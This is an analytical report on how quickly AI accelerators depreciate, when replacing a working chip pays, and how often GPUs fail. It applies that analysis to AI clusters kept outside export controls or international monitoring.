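# GPU depreciation and the cost of keeping an AI cluster running outside regulation

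## Lifetimes, costs and clusters outside regulation

An AI cluster is a large group of computers wired together to work on one task, usually training an AI model or answering its users' requests (inference). Nearly all of the arithmetic is done by accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and manufacturers keep releasing faster ones. Nvidia shipped the A100 in 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024, the flagships of three successive generations called Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. It scheduled a fourth, Rubin, for 2026.

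Replacing AI accelerators costs very large sums, and people disagree a good deal about how long they stay useful. Investors care about the lifespan because it affects whether AI companies make money. AI policymakers care because, if accelerators become useless within a few years, a cluster that escapes the rules should decline once it stops getting new chips.

### What a cluster consists of and what it costs

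Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, sorts the equipment into nested layers. The accelerators are at the core. Servers house them, along with ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips in the same box. Switches and cables join the servers into a network so that thousands of chips training one model can constantly exchange results. The outermost layer is the facility, which includes the building, cooling plant and power supply. The leading systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had more than 100,000 accelerators and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

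Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical price of a large American site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion for mechanical and electrical equipment, the building, construction labor and land.

Networking makes up 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which would mean about $5 billion of the $30 billion per gigawatt if buyers spend in the same proportions. Accelerators make up most of a server's price. Epoch AI cites one parts estimate in which a complete server with eight H100s sold for 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. On those ratios, accelerators account for somewhat under half the price of the whole site, but this is only a rough guide because the ratios come from different products and years.

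The parts of a cluster also wear out at different speeds. A building shell, a substation or a grid connection can last for decades with upkeep. Servers and network gear last for years, and how many years is the main point of dispute. An undated cost model by Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its expected life, with interest. On that basis, each dollar spent on servers and network gear costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents. The model puts the total for a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

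Electricity is a small cost by comparison. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon's estimate of $1.3 billion a year for one gigawatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's model assumes cheaper power (8.34 cents) and servers running at 71 percent of capacity, which gives about $0.6 billion a year.

A long-lived building keeps its value only if it can house the next generation of servers, which use more power per rack and often need liquid cooling. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) therefore treats hardware refresh, the replacement of a site's accelerators with newer ones, as a separate stage between building and operation, and traces how early choices about power, cooling and networking affect costs much later.

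### Four lifetimes

The question "How long does a chip last?" has at least four answers. Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $40,000 on its release day. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Lifetime | When it ends | The imagined chip |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier life | The chip trains one of the largest models of the day for the last time, counting from its release | 3 years |
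| Book life | The company's accounts have charged off the whole purchase price | 6 years |
| Economic life | Running the chip no longer earns more than its power, space and upkeep cost | About 7 years |
| Physical life | The chip fails and nobody can repair it | 10 years |

A chip's economic life ends when its rent no longer covers its running cost. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour when new, the rent halves every two years, and power, space and upkeep cost 25 cents an hour. The rent falls to 75 cents after four years and about 38 cents after six, and reaches the running cost a little after seven. From then on, the owner loses money by running the chip, even though it still works.

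If demand for computing instead stops the rent from falling below 75 cents, the same chip keeps earning money until it breaks, and its economic life rises from seven years to ten. Economic life depends on the market as much as on the chip, so an estimate made one year can be wrong the next.

*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also finds that a chip's value approaches zero once power and cooling cost more than its output earns, whatever the depreciation schedule. An owner with a fixed electricity supply may replace a chip that still makes a profit, because a newer one does more computing per watt and would make several times as much from the same power.

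These lifetimes already differ in practice. As anecdotal evidence, the software engineer Sean Goedecke cites Google's statement that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Cloud companies commonly use a book life of five or six years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that past generations stayed in frontier training for roughly four years. Quoting only one of these numbers as "the lifespan" may mislead even if the number is correct.

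### Straight-line depreciation

Companies rarely charge the whole price of a machine against profit in the year they buy it. They spread the price over the book life, and the yearly charge is depreciation. (In everyday use the word also means the loss of market value.) The straight-line method spreads it evenly:

yearly charge = purchase price ÷ book life

A $40,000 chip depreciated evenly over four years adds $10,000 a year to a company's reported costs. Over eight years, it adds $5,000 a year. If the chip brings in $12,000 a year after running costs, the company reports a profit on it in each of the first four years of $2,000 with the four-year life and $7,000 with the eight-year life. The cash flow is the same either way, and so is the total charge over eight years, because the four-year schedule has no charge from the fifth year on. But for an owner of 100,000 such chips, the choice shifts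 reported profit by $500 million a year.

After four years, the company with the eight-year schedule still carries the chip on its books at $20,000. If it scraps the chip then, it must record that $20,000 as a loss at once.

Market value may fall faster than the straight-line schedule. In a December 2025 report on SpaceDaily, the financial analyst Gil Luria warned that accelerators lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. On that estimate, the $40,000 chip would sell for $4,000 to $6,000 when its book value on the eight-year schedule would still be $20,000 to $25,000. Gaps like this underlie the investor Michael Burry's estimate, reported by Fortune (2025), that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

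A secret military program publishes no accounts and has no shareholders, so book life does not constrain it. Published book lives are still useful evidence of how long anyone's chips last, since they reflect the expectations of owners with thousands of accelerators, although those owners gain from a long estimate.

### Three kinds of cluster outside regulation

A cluster outside regulation is a large group of linked accelerators that no government with AI or export rules can inspect, license or shut down in practice. Whether a cluster qualifies depends on which government's rules are meant. A cluster in China is subject to China's own AI rules, but the US, whose rules restrict the cluster's chips, cannot send inspectors there. Three situations fit the description, and they differ mainly in what the owner can buy.

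An embargoed cluster belongs to a state, or to a company under that state's protection, to which chipmakers may not freely sell the best chips. China is the main case. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the United States has since 2022 required an export license for the highest-performance chips and by default refused licenses for China. A Chinese owner can still openly hire engineers and buy power plants, transformers, buildings and Chinese accelerators from firms such as Huawei. The rules for weaker Nvidia models have changed several times. Nvidia sold China the H800, a cut-down H100, until October 2023, and the much slower H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. Washington later decided to allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that this would help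 Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to make its own chips.

An embargoed owner can sometimes smuggle in chips it cannot buy openly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from indictments and press investigations, which cover only some of the smuggling.

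A concealed cluster is one hidden in breach of an agreement that its host country has signed. No such agreement exists yet, but several drafts do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that states gather accelerators into monitored sites, and that any group above the equivalent of 16 H100s be monitored. A state planning to cheat can buy chips on the open market until it signs, when that supply stops. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Small quantities could still be stolen in transit.

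The owner of a concealed cluster can still buy electricity and cooling equipment openly, but both can reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers that are visible to satellites. At 1,000, its air-cooled chillers look like those of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-meter container. They also report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to an owner and could probably trace much of the rest, which leaves a rough ceiling on the order of a million chips that could be in concealed clusters.

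Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China sign such a deal and locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The forecasters estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The project would have to keep many of those chips working that long or find replacements.

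An offshore cluster is on a ship, in orbit, or in a place where the government has few rules or does not enforce them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies observes in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper on a since-withdrawn US export rule, that cloud companies tend to move to places with cheap power and few hurdles. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that separate national regimes leave gaps that people tend to use to evade controls.

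An offshore owner can buy nearly everything openly, including top accelerators, as long as the exporting country grants any license it requires, but that permission can end. A ship on the high seas remains under the law of the state whose flag it flies, and a satellite under the law of the state that registered it, so either one is outside regulation only if that state doesn't enforce its rules. Failed servers are also hard to replace in orbit, and refreshing the hardware there requires another launch.

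### The argument step by step

The belief that short chip life limits clusters outside regulation appears in work on both finance and AI governance. In finance, Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives accelerators a useful life of one to three years, which it attributes to both obsolescence and wear. In governance, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes a lifetime of around three years, or an upgrade every two. It counts this "inbuilt planned obsolescence" as a protection, because an attacker who defeats a chip's security features gains only as long as the chip matters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that even chips in a government reserve would lose value as hardware improved.

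1. Accelerators age fast, within about three to five years. Each lifetime needs its own evidence here. Failure records measure physical life, and rents and resale prices measure economic life. The dates of large training runs measure frontier life, which is where the three-to-five-year figure fits best. Company accounts show what owners expect, or would like investors to expect.

2. So the owner must replace them often. This is a question for replacement theory, the branch of economics that asks when it pays to scrap a working machine. A chip past its frontier life still computes as fast as it did when new, so the step holds for an owner who must match the leaders and may fail for one who only needs a fixed amount of computing.

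3. So the owner must find money and fresh chips again and again. Market prices and cost models give the size of the bill. Reports from computing centers that lost their normal suppliers bear on the chips, and the two problems can come apart. The head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whom IFP quotes, said that money had never been his firm's problem and that the bans on chip shipments were.

4. So a cluster outside regulation is far harder to keep than to build. Cost models can test this as a claim about money, and Epoch AI's 2025 split already sets a hurdle for it. If hardware is $30 billion of a $44 billion site, replacing all of it once at the same price costs about two-thirds of the original outlay, so refreshes overtake the first build only at the second one. As a claim about supply the step can hold much sooner. The owner of a concealed cluster may have the money for a full refresh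 and find nobody able to sell one, and then everything depends on how long the existing chips keep running.

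## Theory: when it pays to replace a working chip

The owner of a working H100 can run it, switch it off, or replace it with a newer chip. Under replacement theory, the owner compares these options by what each will earn from now on. The purchase price doesn't affect the comparison, because that money is gone whichever option the owner picks.

### The two rules

Let w be the value of one hour of the old chip's work. For an owner who rents the chip out, w is the rent. For an owner who uses it privately, w is whatever the work is worth to them, which may be far from the market rent. Let c₁ be the hourly cost of power, repair and hosting (the space, cooling plant and power connection). The owner keeps the chip running while

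w > c₁

A new chip does k times as much work per hour and costs c₂ an hour to run. It also has a purchase price P, which the owner must recover with interest. If r is the yearly interest rate and T the number of years the owner expects to keep the chip, the yearly capital charge A is

A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

This is the formula for the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. A $50,000 chip held for five years at 10 percent interest costs $13,190 a year, or $1.51 for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. With A expressed per hour, replacement pays when the new chip leaves a larger surplus than the old one:

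k·w − c₂ − A > w − c₁

Collecting the w terms gives the rent above which a swap pays:

w > (A + c₂ − c₁) / (k − 1)

The old chip has a big advantage in this comparison because it carries no capital charge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prices an hour on an A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, at about 78 cents: 64 cents for depreciation over three years, 8 cents for power and 6 cents for maintenance. After three years the hour costs only 14 cents, and a new chip has to compete with that figure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, likewise found that buying the server is the main cost of running a GPU cloud and that hosting is a minor one.

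If somebody will buy the old chip, keeping it means giving up the sale price. The owner should spread that price over the chip's remaining years and subtract it from the chip's surplus, which makes replacement pay sooner.

### An H100 against a B300

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the server also draws power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a maximum of 8.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, or 1.06 kilowatts per chip. Zhuang and colleagues multiply server power by 1.3 to 1.5 to cover cooling and electrical losses. At 1.3, each H100 uses 1.38 kilowatts of the site's supply. The B300 is a 2025 chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia lists the eight-chip B300 server at 14.5 kilowatts, which comes to 2.36 kilowatts per chip on the same basis.

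Hosting costs about 20 cents an hour for each kilowatt of server power, based on Epoch AI's facility costs. Zhuang and colleagues use 3 percent of the purchase price a year for repair. The example assumes that the H100 cost $30,000 and that a B300 costs $50,000, including its share of the server. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts a rack of 72 slightly older Blackwell chips at $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip.

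| Cost per chip per hour | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $0.14 | $0.24 |
| Hosting | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Repair | $0.10 | $0.17 |
| Running cost | $0.45 | $0.77 |
| Capital charge | none (already spent) | $1.51 |

That leaves k, the speed ratio. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations a second for the H100 and 72,000 trillion for the eight-chip B300 server, or 9,000 trillion per chip. So k is 2.27. (The H100 figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros, and the comparison takes the B300 figure to be on the same footing.)

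Running the H100 stops paying when its rent falls below 45 cents an hour. Replacing it with a B300 pays when the rent is above (1.51 + 0.77 − 0.45) / (2.27 − 1), or $1.44. At that rent, either chip leaves a surplus of 99 cents an hour. Replacement needs a high rent because the B300's only advantage is the extra work it does, and at low rents that extra work doesn't cover its price.

The type of work matters more than the price of electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a baseline of 20.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for power generated from gas. An owner with that power cost should stop running the H100 at 60 cents instead of 45. For inference in four-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers, the B300 runs twice as fast as it does in eight-bit, while the H100 has no faster mode than eight-bit. This raises k to 4.55, and the swap pays from 52 cents instead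 of $1.44.

### Short of space, short of power, short of chips

The swap rule assumes that the new chip has to take the old one's place. An owner with spare power, space and money can run both, so scrapping a chip that still earns money makes sense only when one of those is scarce. On the example's figures, buying a B300 pays whenever an H100 rents for more than $1.00, and the owner can keep the H100 running beside it until the rent drops to 45 cents.

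If the owner has a fixed number of places for chips, the threshold is the $1.44 above. The threshold changes if power is the limit, because a B300 uses 1.71 times as much power as an H100. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman 2026) describes a 50-megawatt data center that can get no more electricity from the grid. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, replacing all the old ones doubles the site's computing without using more power. With real chips, the gain depends on the type of work. Fifty megawatts would run about 36,200 H100s or 21,200 B300s, and the B300s would do only a third more eight-bit work but about 2.7 times as much four-bit work.

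An owner in this position should compare surplus per kilowatt. If p₁ and p₂ are the power draws of the old and new chips, replacement pays when

(k·w − c₂ − A) / p₂ > (w − c₁) / p₁

For eight-bit work, an owner short of power should replace H100s with B300s only when an H100 rents for more than $2.70 an hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes a spot price of $2.40, so that owner should keep the H100s, while an owner short of places to install GPUs should switch. Both would replace sooner than an owner with enough places and power for both chips, who has no reason to scrap an H100 until it stops covering its running cost. For four-bit work, the power-limited threshold falls to 53 cents, so the owner short of power should switch at almost any rent at which the H100 still makes money.

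Datasheet speeds probably understate the advantage of newer chips on large jobs. Splitting a job across more chips loses efficiency because the chips spend more time exchanging results. *Wattlytics* (2026), a study of how to choose GPUs under fixed budgets, found that low-power chips did not come out ahead even under a power limit, because these losses grew with the number of chips. That would favor 21,200 B300s over 36,200 H100s. However, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that performance gains have generally come with higher power use and prices, so comparing one chip with another overstates the new one's advantage.

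Advice to replace chips quickly tends to be based on energy efficiency. *CEO-DC* (2025) reports a recommendation to replace GPUs that serve language models every two years, because their energy efficiency doubles every three years, and to replace CPUs every four. This may be sensible for a cloud company that can buy any chips it wants.

An owner who can't get new chips has only the running rule to follow, and should keep an old chip on while its work is worth more than 45 cents an hour. If the owner has built a site with no other use, switching the chip off doesn't save the hosting cost, and the threshold drops to 24 cents. Any new chips that do arrive should go in beside the old ones as long as there is enough power. This describes an embargoed cluster fairly well, since its owner can add power. A concealed cluster is worse off, because its owner has to keep power use low and can't buy the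 newer chips that do more work per watt.

Such an owner can also use engineering to compensate for weaker chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a language model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand V100s bought for $60 each. Nvidia launched the V100 at $10,000. Each one is far weaker than an H100, so the method relies on careful software to spread the work over many of them. The paper covers inference, not large training runs, which need far more communication between chips.

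Some owners can buy chips only at a premium. If a B300 costs $100,000 instead of $50,000, the capital charge doubles to $3.01 an hour and the swap threshold for eight-bit work rises from $1.44 to $2.62.

| Owner's situation | Swap pays above (eight-bit work) | Swap pays above (four-bit work) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places | $1.44 | $0.52 |
| Fixed power supply | $2.70 | $0.53 |
| Fixed number of places, B300 at double price | $2.62 | $0.94 |
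| No new chips for sale | never | never |

### Why a premium lengthens the holding time

The thresholds apply to a single decision. An owner who expects to replace chips repeatedly must also choose how long to keep each one, and a simple model shows how the price affects that choice.

Suppose each chip costs P, has no resale value, and stays in service for T years. Every year it falls further behind the newest chip. After one year the owner earns b dollars a year less than a new chip would bring in, after two years 2b, and so on. Averaged over the chip's life, the loss from age is bT/2 a year. The purchase costs P/T a year, leaving out interest. The owner wants to minimize

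P/T + b·T/2

A longer life spreads the price over more years but raises the loss from age. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2P/b)

With P at $50,000 and b at $4,000 (an invented figure), the best holding time is five years. It rises to about seven years when P is $100,000 and ten when P is $200,000. An operator who pays a premium outside normal channels should therefore keep hardware longer. This offsets part of the premium, so yearly spending on chips rises by only 41 percent when the price doubles.

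However, b may rise along with P, because the loss from age depends on how much the owner values the extra computing. A company that sells computing at world prices but has to buy its chips from smugglers faces a high P and an ordinary b, so it should hold on to its chips. A military program that considers itself in a race may value extra computing very highly, which would raise b too. If P and b both double, the best holding time doesn't change.

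For a cluster in orbit, the price of a new chip includes the cost of launching it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) compares replacing whole satellites (100 kilowatts and 5 tonnes each) every four years with replacing only their computing cartridges. Replacing whole satellites would require launching 12.5 tonnes a year for each megawatt, compared with 1.25 tonnes for cartridges. Easily replaceable parts lower the effective P by a lot, which shortens the best holding time.

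The same paper gives a formula for how much a fleet delivers when chips both fail and fall behind. Let λ be the share that fails for good each year and g the yearly rate at which the frontier improves. After t years a fraction e^−λt of the chips survives, and each is worth e^−gt of a current chip. Adding this up over T years gives

(1 − e^−(λ+g)T) / (λ + g)

This is the fleet's output measured in years of work by a fleet of the same size that never fails and always has the newest chips. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and the frontier improves by 30 percent a year (g), the old fleet delivers 2.4 years' worth over five years. An owner who needs only a fixed amount of computing can set g to zero, which raises the figure to 4.4. At these invented rates, most of the loss comes from the owner's wish to keep up with everyone else.

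### Rice's growth model

For a whole economy, the equivalent question is how fast the stock of AI hardware adjusts. Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, builds a growth model that combines long-lived conventional capital with AI capacity, which becomes obsolete much faster, raises productivity elsewhere, and produces digital services at low marginal cost. Rice sets the model's parameters to match advanced economies.

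In the model, AI capacity has a half-life of about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. The half-life measures how quickly the stock returns to its long-run level after a disturbance, not how long chips stay useful. If a shock leaves AI capacity 20 percent below that level, the gap shrinks to 10 percent after 21 months and 5 percent after 42. If wear and obsolescence alone drove the adjustment, a seven-quarter half-life would imply a loss of about 9 percent a quarter. But investment also responds to the gap, so the half-life alone isn't enough to infer the depreciation rate.

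Rice's economy closes a gap by buying more hardware, which an embargoed or concealed owner may be unable to do at any speed. The model is more useful for estimating the effect of higher prices. In it, a compute tax equal in size to a two-percentage-point change in quarterly depreciation cuts the long-run AI stock by about a fifth. A smuggler's markup would presumably also reduce the stock, leaving the owner with a smaller cluster as well as an older one.

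### Three-year lives and one-year paybacks

Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware has a productive life closer to three years than to the five or six in company accounts. He puts H100 rents at nearly $8 an hour at their 2024 peak, below $3 in late 2025, and below $1 on the spot market in early 2026. He assumes that customers pay for 60 percent of the hours in a year, then subtracts operating costs, five-year depreciation, and an 8 percent charge on the remaining book value from that revenue. In his calculation, the chip earns good returns for three years but fails to cover its full cost in the fourth.

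But that full cost includes the purchase price, so the calculation measures whether buying the chip was a good investment, not whether the owner should now get rid of it. Brightman accepts this, noting that the chip stays in service because it still covers its operating expenses. He still concludes that an owner with three-year hardware must replace about a third of it every year "just to maintain capacity". This follows only if capacity means competitive position rather than the amount of arithmetic the cluster can do.

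The fourth-year result also depends heavily on the rent. Using the costs from the example above, a $30,000 H100 in its fourth year has $6,000 of depreciation, a capital charge of $960 and running costs of about $3,940. At 60 percent utilization, it must rent for $2.07 an hour to cover these costs, so a rent of $2.40 is enough and $1 is far too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two to three years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year life.

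Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, accept that AI hardware may have a short life but think that quick payback usually offsets it. Their example is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which costs $4.5 million to deploy, including land, building, cooling and electrical equipment, and about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. The economists conclude that a data center pays for itself in about a year, so it makes a profit even if the hardware has a short life. They add that owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

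These are list prices for on-demand rental, and the authors acknowledge that they leave out idle time, failures, overheads and discounts on long contracts. The result holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. At the lowest rent and Brightman's 60 percent utilization, payback takes about 1.2 years. If discounts also halve the revenue, it takes 2.5 years. But if the rent then halves every year from that level, the rack never pays for itself. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast rents fall. Brightman assumes a collapse, while the Bank of Italy economists extrapolate from new chips in a shortage.

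The two sides agree that frequent replacement uses a lot of cash. The largest American cloud companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Brightman estimates that with a three-year hardware life, only about $215 billion of that would add to their stock of capital, and the rest would replace hardware that had lost its value. Carpinelli and colleagues expect a lasting rise in demand to bring a lasting stream of replacement spending, which leaves less profit for shareholders.

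Payback also requires customers. The owner of an offshore cluster that rents out computing could pay for a refresh from the cluster's first year or two of revenue, if rents held up. A secret cluster sells nothing, so its owner has to pay for every refresh with money from elsewhere, however profitable the same chips would be in a commercial cloud.

Whether an owner should replace a chip depends on what old chips rent for, how many fail each year, and how much more a buyer outside normal channels has to pay. These numbers can't be derived from theory. In the example, the rent and the repair allowance came from two different papers, and the doubled price was invented.

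## Failure records: how often accelerators break

An owner who can't buy new chips depends on how long the old ones physically last. The most widely repeated estimate puts the life of a data-center GPU at one to three years. If that were right, a cluster cut off from supply would lose most of its chips within about three years, however much they could still have earned.

### The unnamed architect

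In late 2024, Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, posted on Twitter part of an interview with an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought that GPUs under constant heavy use would last three years at most. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov's article on the news site Tom's Hardware, brought the claim to a much larger audience. According to the article, cloud companies keep their GPUs 60 to 70 percent busy, and at that load a GPU typically lasts one to two years. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity and warned readers not to trust the claim completely, but he found it plausible because a modern accelerator gives off 700 watts of heat or more.

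In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked for the original interview. Tech Fund had posted similar-looking passages from Tegus, a company that pays insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, so he infers that this passage also came from a Tegus call and that the architect had a reason to sound confident. The inference is reasonable but unproven. He also points out that an architect who knew how often Google's GPUs fail would probably have given the rate. The architect was describing chips under heavy load, but people now often cite three years as the best case "under optimal conditions".

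So the claim is one person's rough guess, not a count of failed chips. "Lifespan" may also have meant the time until Google would want something faster, not the chip's physical life. The claim deserves very little weight against records of actual machines, and a calculation in Shilov's article contradicts it.

### Reworking the 9 percent

The calculation uses Meta's report on training Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions. It blamed 148 on GPUs, including the NVLink connections between GPUs in the same server, and 72 on the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each chip. (Shilov prints the 148 as 30.1 percent of the total, but it is 35 percent.) Treating each of these 220 interruptions as a dead chip gives

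220 / 16,384 = 1.34 percent in 54 days

1.34 × 365 / 54 = 9.1 percent a year

Shilov multiplies this annual rate by three to get 27 percent after three years, and adds that failures probably become more common with age. Compounding gives 25 percent, because chips that have already failed can't fail again. Either way, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years, by which time, according to the architect, all of them should have failed.

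A large training run stops whenever one of its chips drops out, and engineers then restart it from the last saved copy. Meta's run stopped nearly eight times a day on average, including four times because of GPUs or their memory. That is one GPU-related interruption for every 11 years of running time per chip, or about 9 percent a year. The attrition rate, the share of chips that fail for good each year, is almost certainly lower, because many of those chips would have worked again after a reset and one bad chip can stop a run several times. The method also misses chips that died without interrupting the run, but there were probably few of these by comparison.

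### What happens after an error

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from an error to a failed chip. It uses logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days.

A GPU can correct a single flipped bit in its memory, but when two bits flip together, it can only detect the error. It then tries to end only the program using the faulty memory and to stop using that part of the memory. At the next reset, it replaces the faulty row with a spare. If this fails, operators reset the GPU or reboot the server. They replace the GPU if the server still fails its health check or if the same GPU keeps producing the error.

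In November 2024 an H100 on Delta had a double-bit memory error. The user's job crashed 11 seconds later, and the server took no new jobs for 19 hours while it waited for a reset, then returned to service. Meta would have counted this as one memory interruption, while Shilov's calculation would have counted the GPU as dead.

Cui and colleagues recorded 24 uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s, or one per 10 chip-years of running time, compared with one per 32 on the A100s. The researchers suspect the reason is the H100's larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes against the A100's 40. Other parts of the H100 did better. The A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors and the H100s had none, although the H100s ran for a much shorter time.

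A few defective chips can produce most of the errors. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), covered 848 GPUs of the A100's generation and listed 38,905 cases in which the chip failed to contain a memory error, 99 percent of them on one GPU. Excluding the worst chips raised the average time between errors on a server from 67 hours to 190. An error log therefore can't give the attrition rate, which requires a count of the cards that operators replaced.

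### Counting replaced cards

Chris Zeoli's September 2026 article *How Long Does a GPU Last?* calculates Delta's yearly replacement rates as 0.36 percent for A100s and 0.82 percent for H100s. These rates are based on six replaced cards, four A100s in 1,099 chip-years (448 chips for about two and a half years) and two H100s in 243 chip-years.

With so few failures, the apparent gap between the two chips could easily be due to chance. If failures happen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100 and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100. One more failure would have raised the H100's rate to 1.2 percent.

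Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions, with liquid cooling, mean temperatures of 40°C for the A100s and 37°C for the H100s, and average utilization of only 51 and 41 percent. The H100 record covers less than five months, which is too short to show much about how the chips will age. The A100 record starts in October 2022, and the earlier version of the study found that most of the serious memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the machine. Six GPUs had double-bit errors and four had failed memory repairs, and the staff probably replaced them. Zeoli's rate for the A100s therefore seems to describe chips that had already survived testing.

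Old GPUs can have low failure rates too, at least after the faulty ones are removed. *DumpsterCluster* describes a cluster of second-hand V100s that were stress-tested before installation, 128 of which then ran for a year without vendor support. The V100 came out in 2018 and the cards were bought in 2024, so some may have been six years old. A reset resolved 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

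The team divides all eight failures by the 128 GPUs and reports a device failure rate of 6.25 percent. Only one GPU failed, a rate of 0.8 percent, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 4.4 percent that is even wider than Delta's. Five of the cluster's 32 CPUs failed, or about 16 percent.

The 9 percent yearly rate calculated from Llama 3 could be much too high. If 14 percent of Meta's 220 interruptions had required a new part, as in the V100 cluster, the rate would be 1.3 percent. This comparison is rough because the V100s were old and served answers, while Meta's H100s were new and used for training.

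*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had previously used only Nvidia GPUs. Meta tracks the hardware-swap rate, the training-failure rate and unplanned downtime separately. The training-failure rate of the AMD chips has more than halved from its peak, after engineers dealt with memory faults and with silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. This relative improvement doesn't give an attrition rate, but it does suggest that part of a new fleet's early trouble comes from engineering problems that skilled staff can fix, which would matter to an owner who has to switch to an unfamiliar brand of chip.

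### Fleets that ran for years

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with one Nvidia GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes. Ostrouchov and colleagues published its failure data in 2020, and *SSH-Net* (2026) uses the data to test a neural network that predicts when GPUs will fail. The cleaned data covers 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. The first failure was a double-bit memory error for 3,093 of them and "falling off the bus", which means that the rest of the computer lost contact with the GPU, for 1,127. The remaining 78 percent had neither failure while on record.

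Ostrouchov and colleagues counted more than 100,000 years of GPU running time, so about 4 percent of GPUs had a first failure each year. That rate is an upper limit on failures that ended a chip's life, since a reset could clear a double-bit error on that generation of GPU.

A GPU's position in Titan's cabinets made a big difference to how long it lasted. Each cabinet held three cages of GPUs stacked on top of one another, and cold air entered from below and warmed as it rose. Goedecke reads the survival curves for the bottom cage as showing more than 95 percent of GPUs alive after three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the lowest GPUs and more than 60 percent of the highest were still alive. These figures imply average attrition of at most 1.7 percent a year for the coolest chips and 8.2 percent for the warmest. Most of the warm chips' losses must have come in the second three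 years, when their attrition could have reached about 14 percent a year. A chip with a low failure rate at age two may not keep it until age ten.

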